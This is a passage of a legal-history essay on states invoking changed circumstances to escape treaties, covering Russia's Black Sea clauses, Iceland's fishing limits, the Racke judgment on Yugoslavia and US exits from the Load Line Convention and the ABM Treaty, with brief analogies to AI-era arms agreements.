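Hungary cited new scientific knowledge when it tried to leave its dam treaty, but Russia in 1870 and Iceland in 1972 cited new technology, as India later did with advances in dam building. Russia argued that armoured warships had made its treaty limits in the Black Sea more dangerous than when it accepted them. Iceland argued that modern fishing fleets threatened the fish stocks it depended on. Neither convinced its treaty partners that it was free to leave, but both got what they wanted within a few years.

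### The closed sea

The Treaty of Paris of 30 March 1856 ended the Crimean War, which Russia had lost to Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and Sardinia. Article XI opened the Black Sea to merchant ships of every nation but "formally and in perpetuity interdicted" it to warships, in the wording reprinted in The Times' *Russia and the Treaties of 1856*. Russia and the Ottoman Empire also agreed to keep no naval arsenals on the Black Sea coast. A convention between them, annexed to the treaty, fixed the number and size of the few warships each could still keep there, and they could not change it without the consent of the treaty's other signatories.

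*The End of the Crimean System* (Mosse, 1961) calls the closing of the Black Sea perhaps the most important single result of the Crimean War. Russians saw it as an insult to their national honour, and their diplomats worked from the start to undo it. Their chance came in 1870, when France was losing a war against Prussia, which was ready to support Russia's claim.

In September 1870 a senior official in the Russian foreign ministry told the Prussian envoy that Russia would simply declare that the treaty no longer applied to the Black Sea, and that British protests would probably remain "platonic". He thought Russia was unlikely to refortify Sevastopol or keep a strong squadron in the Black Sea, and that it wanted to regain its sovereign rights and remove the stain of 1856. If he was right, the government cared more about its status than about any particular kind of ship.

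### One sentence on ironclads

The Russian foreign minister, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, sent his envoys a circular dated 31 October 1870 (19 October in the Russian calendar). The Times article *Russia and the Treaty of 1856* carried a correspondent's detailed summary on 16 November. Gorchakov complained mainly that the arrangement had never protected Russia as promised. Russia had disarmed in the Black Sea, while the Ottomans could keep any number of warships in the Aegean and the Turkish Straits, and Britain and France could gather their fleets in the Mediterranean. The Straits were closed to foreign warships only in peacetime, so in a war even a minor naval power could sail in and find only a few small Russian vessels.

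He also accused the other powers of ignoring the treaty when it suited them. The principalities of Moldavia and Wallachia, whose status the treaty had settled, had united under a foreign prince while the powers looked on. Foreign warships had entered the Straits on various pretexts, and whole squadrons had entered the Black Sea.

Gorchakov mentioned ironclads last, in a single sentence. He wrote that they had been "an unknown and unforeseen contrivance" at the time of the treaty and had considerably increased the "already manifest" inequality between the navies. The tsar therefore no longer considered himself bound by the clauses that limited his rights in the Black Sea. He restored the same rights to the sultan, promised to respect the rest of the treaty, and offered to negotiate a new arrangement.

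The claim that ironclads were unknown in 1856 was an exaggeration. In October 1855, five months before the treaty, three French armoured floating batteries had bombarded the Russian fort at Kinburn, on the Black Sea. Nobody had yet built an armoured warship fit for the open sea, and France launched the first in 1859. Russia's argument therefore depended on how generally one described the change, as Hungary's did in 1997. The negotiators knew that ships could be armoured, but they may not have foreseen that every serious navy would need armoured ships.

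Russia had a better argument than Hungary in another respect, because the Black Sea convention fixed the numbers and sizes of ships, while the Danube treaty let the parties adjust the project as knowledge improved. A small wooden ship that had some value in 1856 had much less against an ironclad, and the limits kept Russia from replacing it with something adequate. But Russia's fleet was still subject to the same limits, so a modern court would probably find that the obligation was the same one, though more dangerous to perform. Gorchakov also weakened his case by using the word "already", which conceded that the limits had been unequal before anyone built an ironclad fleet.

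### Britain objects to the method

The British foreign secretary, Earl Granville, replied on 10 November, according to The Spectator. His letter, reprinted in Papers Past's *Earl Granvill's Reply to Brunnow*, barely discusses the merits of the Russian complaints and does not mention ironclads. Granville said that the question was who had the power to release a state from a treaty, however reasonable its wish to be released, and that only the governments that had made the treaty had that power.

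Russia had alleged certain facts, judged them for itself and announced the result. Granville argued that if any party could do this, each would be bound only to itself, which would mean the "entire destruction of treaties in their essence". Russia's promise to keep the other clauses did little to reassure him. A state that could renounce one clause on its own judgment could renounce the rest in the same way, so the promise only stated what Russia currently wished to do.

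He did say that if Russia had asked the other parties whether "altered circumstances" had made some term unduly harsh on it, Britain would have examined the question with them. The drafters of Article 62 later wanted the plea to serve a similar purpose, as a lawful way to get a reluctant treaty partner to negotiate.

Gorchakov told the British ambassador that Britain would never have made concessions in response to a diplomatic request, but was too prudent and too fond of peace to reject an accomplished fact. Mosse thinks this argument had some merit. In a despatch of 28 November, printed in Papers Past's *Lord Granville's Reply to Prince Gortschakoff*, Granville answered that he knew of no occasion on which Russia had proposed relaxing the treaty to Britain, and that Russia could not justify itself by "the failure of efforts which have never been made".

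It is hard to know who was right, because Russia never asked. The British prime minister, William Gladstone, told Parliament in February 1871 that an application to the powers would have been "perfectly legitimate and regular", according to Hansard, the official record of its debates. By then he risked little by saying so, but some influential people in Britain privately doubted the clauses. Earl Russell, a former prime minister, publicly called for 100,000 militiamen to be mobilised, while admitting to Granville that he had always thought the restriction "too degrading to a Power like Russia". A polite request might therefore have succeeded eventually, though probably not as quickly.

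### The London Declaration and the new treaty

Prussia proposed a conference, and Britain accepted on the understanding that the outcome had not been settled beforehand. That understanding was partly for show, since in early December the Russian ambassador in London gave Granville a draft of the statement he planned to make at the conference and readily accepted Granville's changes. Granville reported that the ambassador knew the result had to satisfy public opinion in England as well as in Russia.

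The conference first met on 17 January 1871, and the powers signed what became known as the London Declaration. It stated as a basic rule of international law that "no Power can liberate itself from the engagements of a Treaty", or modify them, without the consent of the other parties by friendly agreement. On 13 March the same powers signed a new treaty that abolished the Black Sea clauses. Granville explained the terms to the House of Lords that day, as Hansard records. In return, the sultan gained the right to open the Straits in peacetime to the warships of friendly and allied powers if he needed them to enforce the 1856 treaty. A British fleet could now enter the Black Sea at his invitation, which partly compensated the Ottomans for their losses.

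Russia signed a declaration condemning the method it had just used, and eight weeks later it received what it had asked for. The declaration settled the legal position, even if it also helped Britain save face. Russia was free of the clauses because all the parties agreed to abolish them in March 1871; its own announcement of October 1870 had not released it. Other states therefore could not cite the episode as proof that a unilateral announcement was enough to escape a treaty obligation.

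Taken literally, the declaration barred a state from escaping a treaty over its partners' objections, however much circumstances had changed, but the modern rule in Article 62 allows this in principle.

The threat of war also backed the principle. Granville wrote privately to Gladstone that he feared Britain owed its "whole success" to the belief that it was ready to fight. Gladstone disliked hearing that a British envoy had used this threat on Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, and said the threat had no foundation at all. If Russia had not believed Britain might fight, it might have had less reason to attend a conference or sign the declaration.

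### Iceland's fishing limits

A century later, Britain was again resisting a state that wanted to leave an agreement because of new technology. Iceland's government told parliament in 1948, when proposing a law on fishing conservation, that the economy depended almost entirely on fishing near the coast. It argued that protection should grow "in proportion to the growing efficiency of fishing equipment", according to the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1974). At the time, an Anglo-Danish convention of 1901 limited Iceland's exclusive fishing zone to three nautical miles. The convention had an exit clause, so Iceland left lawfully after giving two years' notice in 1949. It then extended its fishing limits in four steps.

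| Year | New limit, in nautical miles | How the dispute with Britain ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 4 | Britain recognised the limit in 1956, after its trawling industry had banned Icelandic fish from British ports |
| 1958 | 12 | Britain sent warships, then accepted the limit in the agreement of 1961 |
| 1972 | 50 | Britain sued and sent warships, then signed an interim agreement in 1973 |
| 1975 | 200 | Britain sent warships, then accepted the limit in 1976 |

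Britain and Iceland made the 1961 agreement by exchanging diplomatic notes. Britain dropped its objection to the 12-mile zone, and Iceland let British boats fish in parts of it for three more years. Iceland also declared that it would keep working to extend its control over the whole continental shelf. It promised to give Britain six months' notice of any extension and agreed that either side could refer a dispute about an extension to the International Court of Justice.

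In August 1971 Iceland told Britain that the clause on the Court had served its purpose, and that it would extend its limits again by September 1972. In February 1972 its parliament, the Althing, resolved that "owing to changed circumstances" the notes no longer applied. Britain, which had consistently said that Iceland could not end the agreement alone, sued in April. Iceland's foreign minister replied that the agreement had ended, and cited the "ever-increasing exploitation" of the fishing grounds. He wrote that because the vital interests of his people were at stake, Iceland would not accept the Court's jurisdiction or appear before it.

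Britain disputed the facts as well as the law. It conceded that individual trawlers had become more efficient, but argued that national fleets were sending fewer of them to Icelandic waters. The total annual catch of cod and other fish that live near the seabed had not changed much since 1960.

### Why the Court did not rule on the trawlers

In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), the International Court of Justice decided by fourteen votes to one that it could hear the case. The Vienna Convention was not yet in force, so the Court applied the customary rule on fundamental change of circumstances, which it thought Article 62 of the Convention largely codified.

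The judges read Iceland's reference to its vital interests as its explanation of why the change was fundamental. They wrote that this fitted "the traditional view" that a change must "imperil the existence or vital development of one of the parties". They did not explicitly say that this was still the law, and Article 62 does not mention vital interests. The phrase echoes the older doctrine of self-preservation, under which each state judged its own needs. Requiring a threat to vital interests as an extra condition would make the plea even harder to use, but if such a threat were enough by itself, each state could again judge for itself when its needs justified escaping a treaty. The 1973 judgment does not support treating such a threat as enough, because the Court also required a radical transformation of the obligations.

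To meet that condition, the Court said, the change must have increased the burden of the remaining obligations so much that performance became "essentially different" from what the state had undertaken. The word "burden" may explain why some lawyers later argued that a high enough cost could satisfy Article 62, as Ali did about the Energy Charter Treaty. But under the Court's test, a heavier burden counts only if it makes the performance itself essentially different.

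The Court applied this formula to the clause on its own jurisdiction, not to the fishing limits. At this stage it had to decide only whether it could hear the case, and the clause in the 1961 notes was Britain's only basis for suing. If the clause's survival had depended on whether trawlers had transformed fishing, the judges would have had to try the whole dispute before deciding whether they had jurisdiction over it. The Court's president, Sir Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, wrote that this would put "the proverbial cart before the horse".

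The judges therefore asked whether better fishing equipment had changed Iceland's duty to let the Court settle a dispute about its fishing limits. It had not, because the two governments had agreed to send disputes over a further extension of those limits to the Court, and this was exactly such a dispute. The obligation had "remained precisely what it was in 1961". The judges left the changes in equipment for the next stage of the case, where they said these might be relevant.

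One could object that the Court separated the clause from the rest of the bargain too easily. Elsewhere in the judgment it called Britain's right to go to court a *sine qua non* and "not merely a severable condition" of the agreement. If the clause could not be separated from the rest, a change that ended the agreement should have ended the clause too.

A good answer to this, though the Court did not put it in these terms, is that the plea concerns obligations "still to be performed", and Iceland had few left. It had never promised to stay at 12 miles, and the three years of British fishing inside the zone had ended long before. Almost all it still had to do under the agreement was give notice of an extension and let the Court rule on any dispute, and better trawlers had changed neither duty.

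The judgment is therefore weak evidence about how a court would treat new technology in general. Suppose Iceland had promised to admit a fixed number of British trawlers for fifty years, and each trawler then came to catch ten times as much. Iceland's duty to admit the boats would be formally the same, but it would be giving up far more fish. It is much harder to say whether that would make the obligation essentially different, and the Court did not have to decide. Iceland would also have had difficulty calling the change unforeseen, because its own government had been warning about more efficient equipment since 1948.

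### The bargain Iceland had already used

Iceland's prime minister had also relied on changes in legal opinion. In 1961 Britain's recognition of a 12-mile zone was worth making concessions for. By 1971 many states, including Britain, claimed such zones. The prime minister told the Althing that Iceland would probably not have made the agreement had it known how things would develop.

The Court agreed that a change in the law can sometimes support the plea, but held that this change did not. Recognition of the 12-mile zone may have been Iceland's motive, but the essential basis of both parties' consent also included having a way to resolve disputes about any later claims. That purpose was as relevant in 1972 as in 1961.

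Iceland had also received what it bargained for. Britain had recognised the zone and the lines from which Iceland measured it, and had withdrawn its boats after three years. The Court called it "particularly inadmissible" for a state to take such benefits and then end the obligations it had accepted in exchange. A state that invokes changed circumstances after receiving most of a treaty's benefits can expect little sympathy from a court.

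Britain had argued more broadly that the plea only entitles a state to call for termination and, if its partners disagree, to put the dispute before a body with the power to decide it. On this view, a state could not end a treaty by an announcement that nobody could challenge. This repeated Granville's objection, except that Britain now accepted that an independent body might release a state without its partners' consent. The Court did not rule on the general point, because the 1961 notes already provided for a judge to settle disputes.

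### From 50 miles to 200

Iceland ignored the proceedings. In August 1972 the Court ordered it not to enforce the new limit against British boats while the case was pending, and told Britain to keep its annual catch to 170,000 tons. Britain complied, but Iceland replied that the order did not bind it and began enforcing the limit in September. Its patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers, the Royal Navy arrived to protect them, and British and Icelandic ships rammed each other.

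The judgment of February 1973 did not change Iceland's behaviour. In November the two prime ministers agreed on a two-year interim arrangement, based on a British catch of about 130,000 tons a year. Early in 1972 Britain had offered to limit itself to 185,000 tons of demersal fish. Although it had since won in court, it accepted a limit lower than both its own offer and the Court's figure.

On 25 July 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled on the main dispute. It held by ten votes to four that Iceland could not enforce the 50-mile limit against Britain or exclude British boats from the waters between 12 and 50 miles, according to *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland) (Merits)* (1974). But Iceland had preferential rights in those waters because it depended heavily on fishing. These rights entitled it to a larger share but did not end Britain's long-standing rights,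 and the two states had to negotiate a fair division. The British minister Roy Hattersley welcomed a "clear verdict", according to Hansard (1974).

The verdict had little practical effect. When the interim agreement expired in November 1975, Iceland was already claiming 200 miles, and the confrontations at sea resumed. Iceland threatened to leave NATO, which needed the island's position in the North Atlantic to track Soviet submarines. In June 1976, after NATO mediation, Britain accepted the 200-mile zone, and it soon declared a similar one. In 1982 the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made 200 miles the international standard for a coastal state's control over fishing.

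Within ten years of the lawsuit, Iceland had far more than the 50 miles it had claimed. The Court was still right about the law in 1974, which did not yet entitle a state to exclude others so far from shore. Customary law changes partly because some states claim more than it allows and others stop objecting, and Iceland was one of many coastal states claiming wider waters.

### How far the pattern holds

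Russia and Iceland both lost the legal argument but got the substance of what they wanted by other means. Russia got a new treaty from the same parties in less than five months. Iceland won a series of concessions from Britain, and general international law later changed to support its claim. One could conclude that a government with a weak legal case should act first and wait for the law to change.

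Two cases are too few to support that advice, and both are well known partly because the claimant benefited. France's plea against Switzerland failed in 1932, and Hungary remained bound by its dam treaty. Governments that considered such a plea and dropped it rarely appear in the case law.

The new technology also explains less of the outcome than the claims suggest. Russia succeeded because France was losing a war, Prussia was friendly, and neither Britain nor the Ottomans wanted to fight over the clauses. It would probably have got the same treaty without Gorchakov mentioning ironclads. Fishing technology mattered more for Iceland, since fear of overfishing gave coastal states a reason to claim wider zones. But it influenced the law through politics and gradual changes in custom, and Iceland failed when it used the technology as a ground to escape the 1961 agreement.

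Russia was a great power and Iceland had a handful of patrol boats, so relative strength does not explain the results either. Both faced an opponent that cared less about the disputed right than about avoiding a wider conflict. Both also complained of technology that favoured their rivals. In this they are closer to a weaker state that finds its treaty limits dangerous after an AI breakthrough than to the state leading in AI, which would be asking for release after gaining the advantage.

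## The European Community and Yugoslavia, 1991: a suspension a court upheld

Iceland and Hungary both lost before an international court. The best-known judgment with the opposite outcome is *A. Racke* (1998), from the Court of Justice of the European Communities. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had suspended a trade agreement with Yugoslavia because of the war there. A dispute over customs duty on wine from Kosovo brought the suspension before the Community's own court, which let it stand.

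### Skipping the notice period

The Community, its member states and Yugoslavia signed the cooperation agreement in Belgrade on 2 April 1980. It was meant to support Yugoslavia's economic and social development and to strengthen relations between the two sides. A later protocol required the Community to reduce its duties on up to 545,000 hectolitres of Yugoslav wine a year. The agreement had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice.

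By the autumn of 1991 Yugoslavia was at war and breaking up. The warring parties agreed to a ceasefire in The Hague on 4 October, and two days later the Community announced that it would end its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia if they broke the ceasefire. The fighting continued, and on 11 November the Council of ministers from the member states suspended the agreement with immediate effect. A regulation that took effect on 15 November withdrew the trade concessions. Its preamble stated that the hostilities and their economic consequences were "a radical change in the conditions" under which the parties had concluded the agreement.

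On 25 November the Council also used the exit clause, which required six months' notice. That would have kept the concessions in force until about the end of May 1992, so pleading changed circumstances mainly let the Community skip the notice period.

In December the Council restored similar concessions for many goods from Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia, Macedonia and Slovenia, and in February 1992 it added Montenegro and extended the concessions to wine. Because Serbia received none of them, the whole operation looks much like a sanction.

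Racke, a German importer, had stored wine from Kosovo, then part of Serbia, in its customs warehouse. On 7 May 1992 it released the wine for sale and claimed the reduced duty. The customs office in Mainz demanded the full rate. A German finance court sided with Racke on the wine imported before 15 November 1991, but for the rest it held that the war justified the suspension.

Racke appealed to Germany's Federal Finance Court. The judges accepted that the war and the break-up had fundamentally changed the circumstances behind the agreement, but they were not convinced that this had radically altered the obligations in what was essentially an economic treaty. They were also unsure whether the Community could suspend the treaty without formal notice or a waiting period, so they referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

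### How an importer could rely on the rule

The Community's institutions tried to stop the judges from ruling on the question. The Commission, the Community's executive, doubted that an importer could rely on rules that govern relations between the Community and another state. The Council argued that even if the suspension broke international law, the remedy might be damages rather than reinstatement of the agreement.

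The Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected both arguments. The Community was not a party to the Vienna Convention, but it had to respect international law when it used its powers, so the customary rule on changed circumstances bound its institutions. Although that rule was not written to protect importers, the 1980 agreement contained a promise on wine duties clear and precise enough for an importer to enforce in a national court. The regulation had taken that right away, so Racke could ask whether the Council had met the conditions of the changed-circumstances rule.

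A victory for Racke would have had limited effects. Castillo de la Torre (1998), in *Derecho comunitario, derecho de los tratados y sanciones económicas*, reads the judgment to mean that importers would have regained the lower duty inside the Community, but the suspension between the Community and Yugoslavia would have remained a separate matter.

### Peace, one Yugoslavia, and the duty on wine

The judges let Racke make its argument but gave it little chance of winning. They said that because the rules were complex and some of the concepts imprecise, they would ask only whether the Council had made "manifest errors of assessment". This vagueness, which had worried delegates at Vienna, therefore helped the Council.

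The judges then named two conditions. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform their obligations. The judges did not discuss whether the parties had foreseen the change.

To assess the essential basis of the agreement, the judges looked at its preamble and first article. These set out very broad aims, including more balanced trade, the welfare of both populations and the development of Yugoslavia as a whole. The judges concluded that cooperation on that scale could not start or continue without peace and institutions able to carry it out throughout Yugoslav territory.

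This fits well with the Hungarian case nine months earlier, in which the International Court of Justice looked for a close link between the change and the treaty's purpose. A programme to develop Yugoslavia needs a functioning Yugoslavia, while a dam on the Danube can produce electricity under any political system.

The reasoning on the second condition is much weaker. The judges quoted a passage from the preamble to the regulation and saw no manifest error in it. But that passage describes a radical change in the conditions under which the parties made the agreement, whereas the test requires a radical change in the obligations they still had to perform. The Community had promised to charge a lower duty on a certain quantity of wine, and the war did not alter that promise. Castillo de la Torre, who worked at the court as a legal secretary, finds the reasoning hard to fault. It is difficult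 to agree with him, because the judges never really answered the German court's doubt.

Racke pointed out that some trade with Yugoslavia was bound to continue and that the Community could have kept granting the reduced duties. The judges accepted this but replied that the plea does not require performance to be impossible. That is clearly right, since impossibility is a separate ground with its own article. They added that "there was no point in continuing to grant preferences" to stimulate trade while Yugoslavia was breaking up.

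That second reply concerns the purpose of the agreement more than the obligation. The International Court of Justice had said almost the same thing about the missing dam at Nagymaros, but there the judges kept the treaty in force and adjusted how the parties should carry it out. The Council's behaviour does not support the argument either. By February 1992 it was offering the other republics a wine quota of 545,000 hectolitres, the same as before, so it must have thought that preferences still had some use.

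A better defence of the result is that the decisive change was arguably the dissolution of Yugoslavia and not the war alone, as Zrilič (2022) suggests in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*. The Community had promised to help develop one country. If that country was ceasing to exist, the same tariff cut would have benefited several successor states, some of them fighting each other, and that is plausibly a different obligation from the one of 1980. The court only hinted at this in its judgment.

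The Community had issued public warnings in October but had not given the formal notice required by Article 65 of the Vienna Convention. The judges dealt with this quickly, holding that the article's specific procedural requirements were not customary law. Castillo de la Torre says most writers agree. He quotes the Spanish jurist Antonio Remiro Brotóns, who thought that custom lets a state acting in good faith suspend a treaty once it has notified the other parties that it intends to end the treaty. Before ending it, the state must give them a reasonable time to respond and must consider their views.

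### What deference does to a strict rule

The drafters of Article 62 worded it to favour keeping the treaty in cases of doubt, but a court that reviews only for manifest error gives the benefit of the doubt to the government that wants to leave.

When reasonable people could disagree about whether a war has radically transformed a state's obligations, two courts can apply the same conditions to the same facts and reach opposite results. An international court that applies the test in full has to decide the question itself, and it rejects the plea unless it is persuaded. A court that checks only for manifest error accepts the government's view if it is tenable.

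Castillo de la Torre notes that the Luxembourg judges interpreted the agreement themselves to decide what had been essential to it, but deferred to the Council on whether the hostilities had radically transformed the obligations under it, which he regards as a more factual and technical matter. The judges were therefore more lenient on the condition that is usually hardest to meet, the one on which Iceland failed in 1973 and most of Hungary's arguments failed in 1997.

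If a Hungarian court had asked only whether the government was obviously wrong about the effect of losing its political bloc, its economic system and much of the project's expected return, it might well have let Hungary's termination of the treaty stand.

There are respectable reasons for courts to defer here. Judges are badly placed to assess a war abroad, and Castillo de la Torre notes that national courts generally leave governments some room in foreign affairs. Striking down the regulation would also have weakened the Community's position in the Yugoslav conflict. Castillo de la Torre sees the judgment as at least a warning that such decisions remain subject to the courts, but he thinks the institutions probably have little to fear because review of the more political questions is so limited.

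### The record before courts

Kolb writes in *The Law of Treaties* that the plea has not succeeded before an international tribunal since the Vienna Convention entered into force. The Yugoslav case at first seems to contradict him, because states created the Court of Justice by treaty and its judges come from several countries.

But the court was the Community's own, reviewing the Community's own regulation. Yugoslavia was not a party, and the only written arguments came from Racke, the Council and the Commission, so nobody spoke for the state whose treaty rights were at stake. The judges also did not themselves find that the obligations had been transformed. Kokott and Hoffmeister, in *A. Racke GMBH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*, summarise the judgment as holding that the Council had not violated customary law, which is a fair account of the result but makes the holding sound firmer than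 it was.

The record looks different when international courts are considered separately from the courts of a state or organisation that is party to the treaty. The table combines the main international cases with national court decisions that Kolb and Castillo de la Torre report.

| Court | Who relied on changed circumstances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent Court of International Justice, 1932 | France, citing Switzerland's replacement of cantonal customs with federal customs in 1849 | Rejected, because the old system had not been an essential basis of consent in 1815 |
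| International Court of Justice, 1973 | Iceland | Rejected as a way to escape the Court's jurisdiction |
| International Court of Justice, 1997 | Hungary | Rejected |
| Portuguese courts, 1985 and 1992 | The courts themselves, in cases about a Portuguese decree that conflicted with rules based on a convention on bills of exchange | Accepted |
| Court of Justice of the European Communities, 1998 | The Community | Suspension upheld, for lack of a manifest error |
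| Dutch Council of State, 2008 | The Dutch government | Rejected, because the government had not shown that it met the conditions |

The Dutch decision shows that a court can require its own government to meet the test. In Austria, a claimant instead asked the Constitutional Court to make the government end a bilateral treaty under Article 62, and the court dismissed the claim. There are too few cases to estimate a success rate, but the only two successes in the table came from courts on the side of the party that benefited from the plea.

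A list of judgments also leaves out pleas that the treaty partner accepted. Kulaga reports that the Philippines agreed that the abolition of East Germany was a fundamental change affecting their trade agreement. In 2001 Poland cited its new constitution against seven treaties on cultural and scientific cooperation. Cambodia and Mongolia accepted the claim, several other states did not object, and Cuba said its treaty had ended for other reasons. Few governments would try hard to keep an old cultural agreement, so these examples are weak evidence of what would happen with a treaty that the other side wants to keep.

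### When the only judges are at home

If the other side objects, somebody has to bring the dispute before a court. Rosenne (1971) records repeated attempts, throughout the codification of treaty law, to link such claims to compulsory settlement by a third party. For changed circumstances, those attempts produced only the non-binding conciliation in the Vienna Convention.

Kolb's view of what should happen in a deadlock makes the gap more important. If the other state refuses every reasonable offer, he thinks the aggrieved state should be allowed to end or suspend the treaty on its own, provided it submits to any available means of testing whether it acted lawfully. The other state then has to seek the remedy. This is sensible where a court has jurisdiction, but otherwise the other state has nowhere to take its complaint. A large power can usually make sure of that by declining to accept in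 advance any court's jurisdiction.

That leaves the large power's own courts, which may not help the treaty partner much. Castillo de la Torre, citing the Israeli scholar Eyal Benvenisti, writes that when national judges examine whether a treaty has ended, their decisions can mostly be explained as attempts to justify their government's existing position.

Many disputes over suspended treaties would never reach a court. Racke could challenge the suspension only because the agreement gave importers a right they could enforce in court. Other trade agreements might do the same, depending on the country's law, but arms treaties rarely give private companies or citizens such a right. If a state leading in AI suspended both a trade agreement and an arms treaty, its courts might review only the trade suspension, and only for obvious mistakes.

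A favourable ruling from a domestic court would not release the state from the treaty under international law. The other parties could still treat the suspension as a breach and respond as the law on breach allows.

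## How the United States and Russia left security agreements

In 1991 the European Community pleaded changed circumstances largely to avoid the six-month wait required by its treaty's exit clause. Ten years later President George W. Bush wanted to take the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union. He spent much of 2001 describing how the world had changed since the treaty was signed, an argument that resembled a plea under Article 62. But in December he used the treaty's exit clause, and the United States waited the required six months.

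Great powers have also cited changed circumstances to leave agreements for security reasons, as the United States did with a shipping convention in 1941 and Russia did with a plutonium agreement in 2016. No court ruled on these exits, so they mainly show how governments and their lawyers understood the rule.

### The Load Line Convention, 1941

The International Load Line Convention of 1930 limited how much weight ships could carry on international voyages. In the summer of 1941 the United States was still neutral but had diverted American tankers to a shuttle service moving oil for Britain. On 9 August President Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed that the convention no longer bound the United States "for the duration of the present emergency".

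Roosevelt acted on an opinion from Francis Biddle, the acting Attorney General. Biddle wrote that a treaty stops binding when "the basic conditions upon which it was founded have essentially changed", and that a state harmed by the change has an "unquestioned right" to suspend it. He found that the peacetime conditions the convention assumed were "in almost complete abeyance". He also advised that Roosevelt did not need the Senate or Congress, because the President was not denouncing the treaty.

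Briggs made the most detailed criticism in *The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (1942). He checked Biddle's footnotes and wrote that some of the citations "will trap only those who fail to check them". Biddle had quoted the British jurist Sir John Fischer Williams but left out his conclusion that a state cannot release itself by its own declaration and needs either the other parties' assent or a tribunal's decision. Biddle had also cited a standard textbook's sixth edition, which was not yet in print.

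Briggs also doubted the facts. He could not work out which sixteen occupied maritime states Biddle meant. It was unclear whether the government wanted the suspension because of needs at home or because of its policy of aiding Britain. If the diverted tankers had been working along the American coast, the convention had never applied to them, since it covered only international voyages.

Briggs also objected by citing the common view that the doctrine was a rule for ending treaties, not suspending them. That objection is weaker now, because Article 62 allows a state to suspend a treaty on this ground. Shabtai Rosenne had proposed this in the International Law Commission after Briggs wrote, according to Lissitzyn's *Treaties and Changed Circumstances (Rebus Sic Stantibus)* (1967).

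Under the modern test, Biddle had a decent argument that the war had changed an essential basis of consent, because governments had plausibly written the convention for ordinary commercial shipping. He would have struggled to show that the war had radically transformed the obligations. It made the loading limits much more inconvenient, but they were the same limits the United States had accepted in 1930.

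Nobody tested the American argument for suspending the Load Line Convention. Lissitzyn found that eight Latin American parties consented and that no state appears to have protested. The State Department's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency*, a list of diplomatic papers, shows that Washington exchanged telegrams with its ambassador in London for a month before the proclamation. Britain had little reason to complain about American ships carrying more cargo. Briggs pointed out that the consent of eight parties did not prove that the United States had followed the convention's own procedure, and neither Roosevelt nor Biddle had claimed that it did.

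In a proclamation of 21 December, Truman (1945) called the suspension "no longer necessary or desirable" and revoked it from 1 January 1946.

Two years earlier, in 1939, Roosevelt had suspended the London Naval Treaty of 1936 because the war in Europe had made it impossible to limit navies. His notice also relied on changed circumstances, but *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001) records that he gave it under a provision of the treaty that allowed suspension. He therefore did not need the general doctrine.

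### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty), which had no end date, in May 1972. Each promised not to build a defence of its whole territory against long-range missiles, but could have two limited defensive sites, which a later protocol cut to one. The treaty also banned them from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

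Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if "it decides" that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The notice had to state those events. From the start, the United States interpreted this clause so broadly that even a failed negotiation might count as an extraordinary event. *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol, 2002) reports that the United States declared when it signed that its supreme interests could be in jeopardy if the two sides did not agree on further limits to strategic arms within five years.

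On 2 May 2001 Bush announced that he intended to build missile defences beyond what the ABM Treaty allowed. He said that in 1972 the Soviet threat was real and few other countries had nuclear weapons. He argued that Russia was no longer an enemy, that more countries now had nuclear weapons or wanted them, and that some of the "least responsible states" had ballistic missile technology. He objected to a treaty that "prohibits us from pursuing promising technology to defend ourselves". In *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, Kirgis (2001) thought the president was preparing to plead changed circumstances.

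The government's lawyers could also base the plea on the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991. A 1997 agreement to replace it with four successor states as parties to the treaty had never entered into force. In a footnote to their memo of 15 November 2001, Yoo and Delahunty of the Justice Department wrote that one could argue "with considerable force" that the treaty had not survived the Soviet collapse.

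On 13 December Bush announced that he had given notice under Article XV, the treaty's exit clause, without relying on either argument. He cited the attacks of 11 September and the danger from terrorists and from "rogue states" seeking weapons of mass destruction. The diplomatic note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine repeated the clause's wording. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

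President George W. Bush had good reason not to plead a fundamental change of circumstances when he announced the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2001. The superpowers had concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 because they feared that nuclear weapons would spread, so they could hardly claim that this spread was unforeseen when they signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. The ABM Treaty's main obligation, not to build a national missile defence, was also the same in 2001 as at the start. Compliance had arguably become more dangerous, but the International Court of Justice had rejected the same plea from Iceland and Hungary because their obligations had not become essentially different.

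Kirgis noticed a possible opening in the wording of Article 62, though the Court's decisions give it little support. The English text requires the change to transform the "extent" of the obligations, but the French text uses *portée*, which could also mean "impact". A state could then argue that an unchanged promise now affects it in a radically different way. That reading would help any government that complains about new technology, since new weapons usually change how a promise affects a state without changing the promise's terms.

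*The Doctrine "Rebus Sic Stantibus" and the 1972 ABM Treaty* (Andem, 2002) tested the US withdrawal against Article 62 anyway. It quoted Bush's remark that the treaty "codified a hateful relationship" that no longer existed, and concluded that such reasons were not legally sound under the Vienna Convention. Russia had succeeded the Soviet Union, still had its strategic forces, and wanted to keep the treaty. This answers the argument about the Soviet collapse well, because the treaty regulated missile defences and both sides still had missiles.

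But Andem never discussed Article XV. He argued that no state may denounce a treaty without the other parties' consent, although the Soviet Union had consented in 1972 to withdrawal under that article. His paper shows that a plea under Article 62 would probably have failed, not that the withdrawal was unlawful.

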